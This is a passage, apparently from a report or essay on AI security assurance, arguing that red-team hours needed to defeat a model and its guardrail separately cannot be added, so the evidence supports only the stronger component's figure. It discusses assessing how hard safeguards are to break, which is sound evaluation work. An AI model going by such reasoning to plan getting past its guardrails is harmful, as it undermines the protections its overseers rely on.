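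Two suppliers' effort figures can't be added together either. Suppose a team needs at least 6 hours to defeat the model alone and at least 10 to defeat the guardrail alone. A similar team should need at least 10 hours to defeat both, because anything that gets past both also gets past the guardrail. The separate figures don't support a claim of 16 hours, since the attempt that defeats the guardrail may also defeat the model. As with the Fréchet limit, the evidence supports only the stronger component's figure until someone attacks the assembled system.
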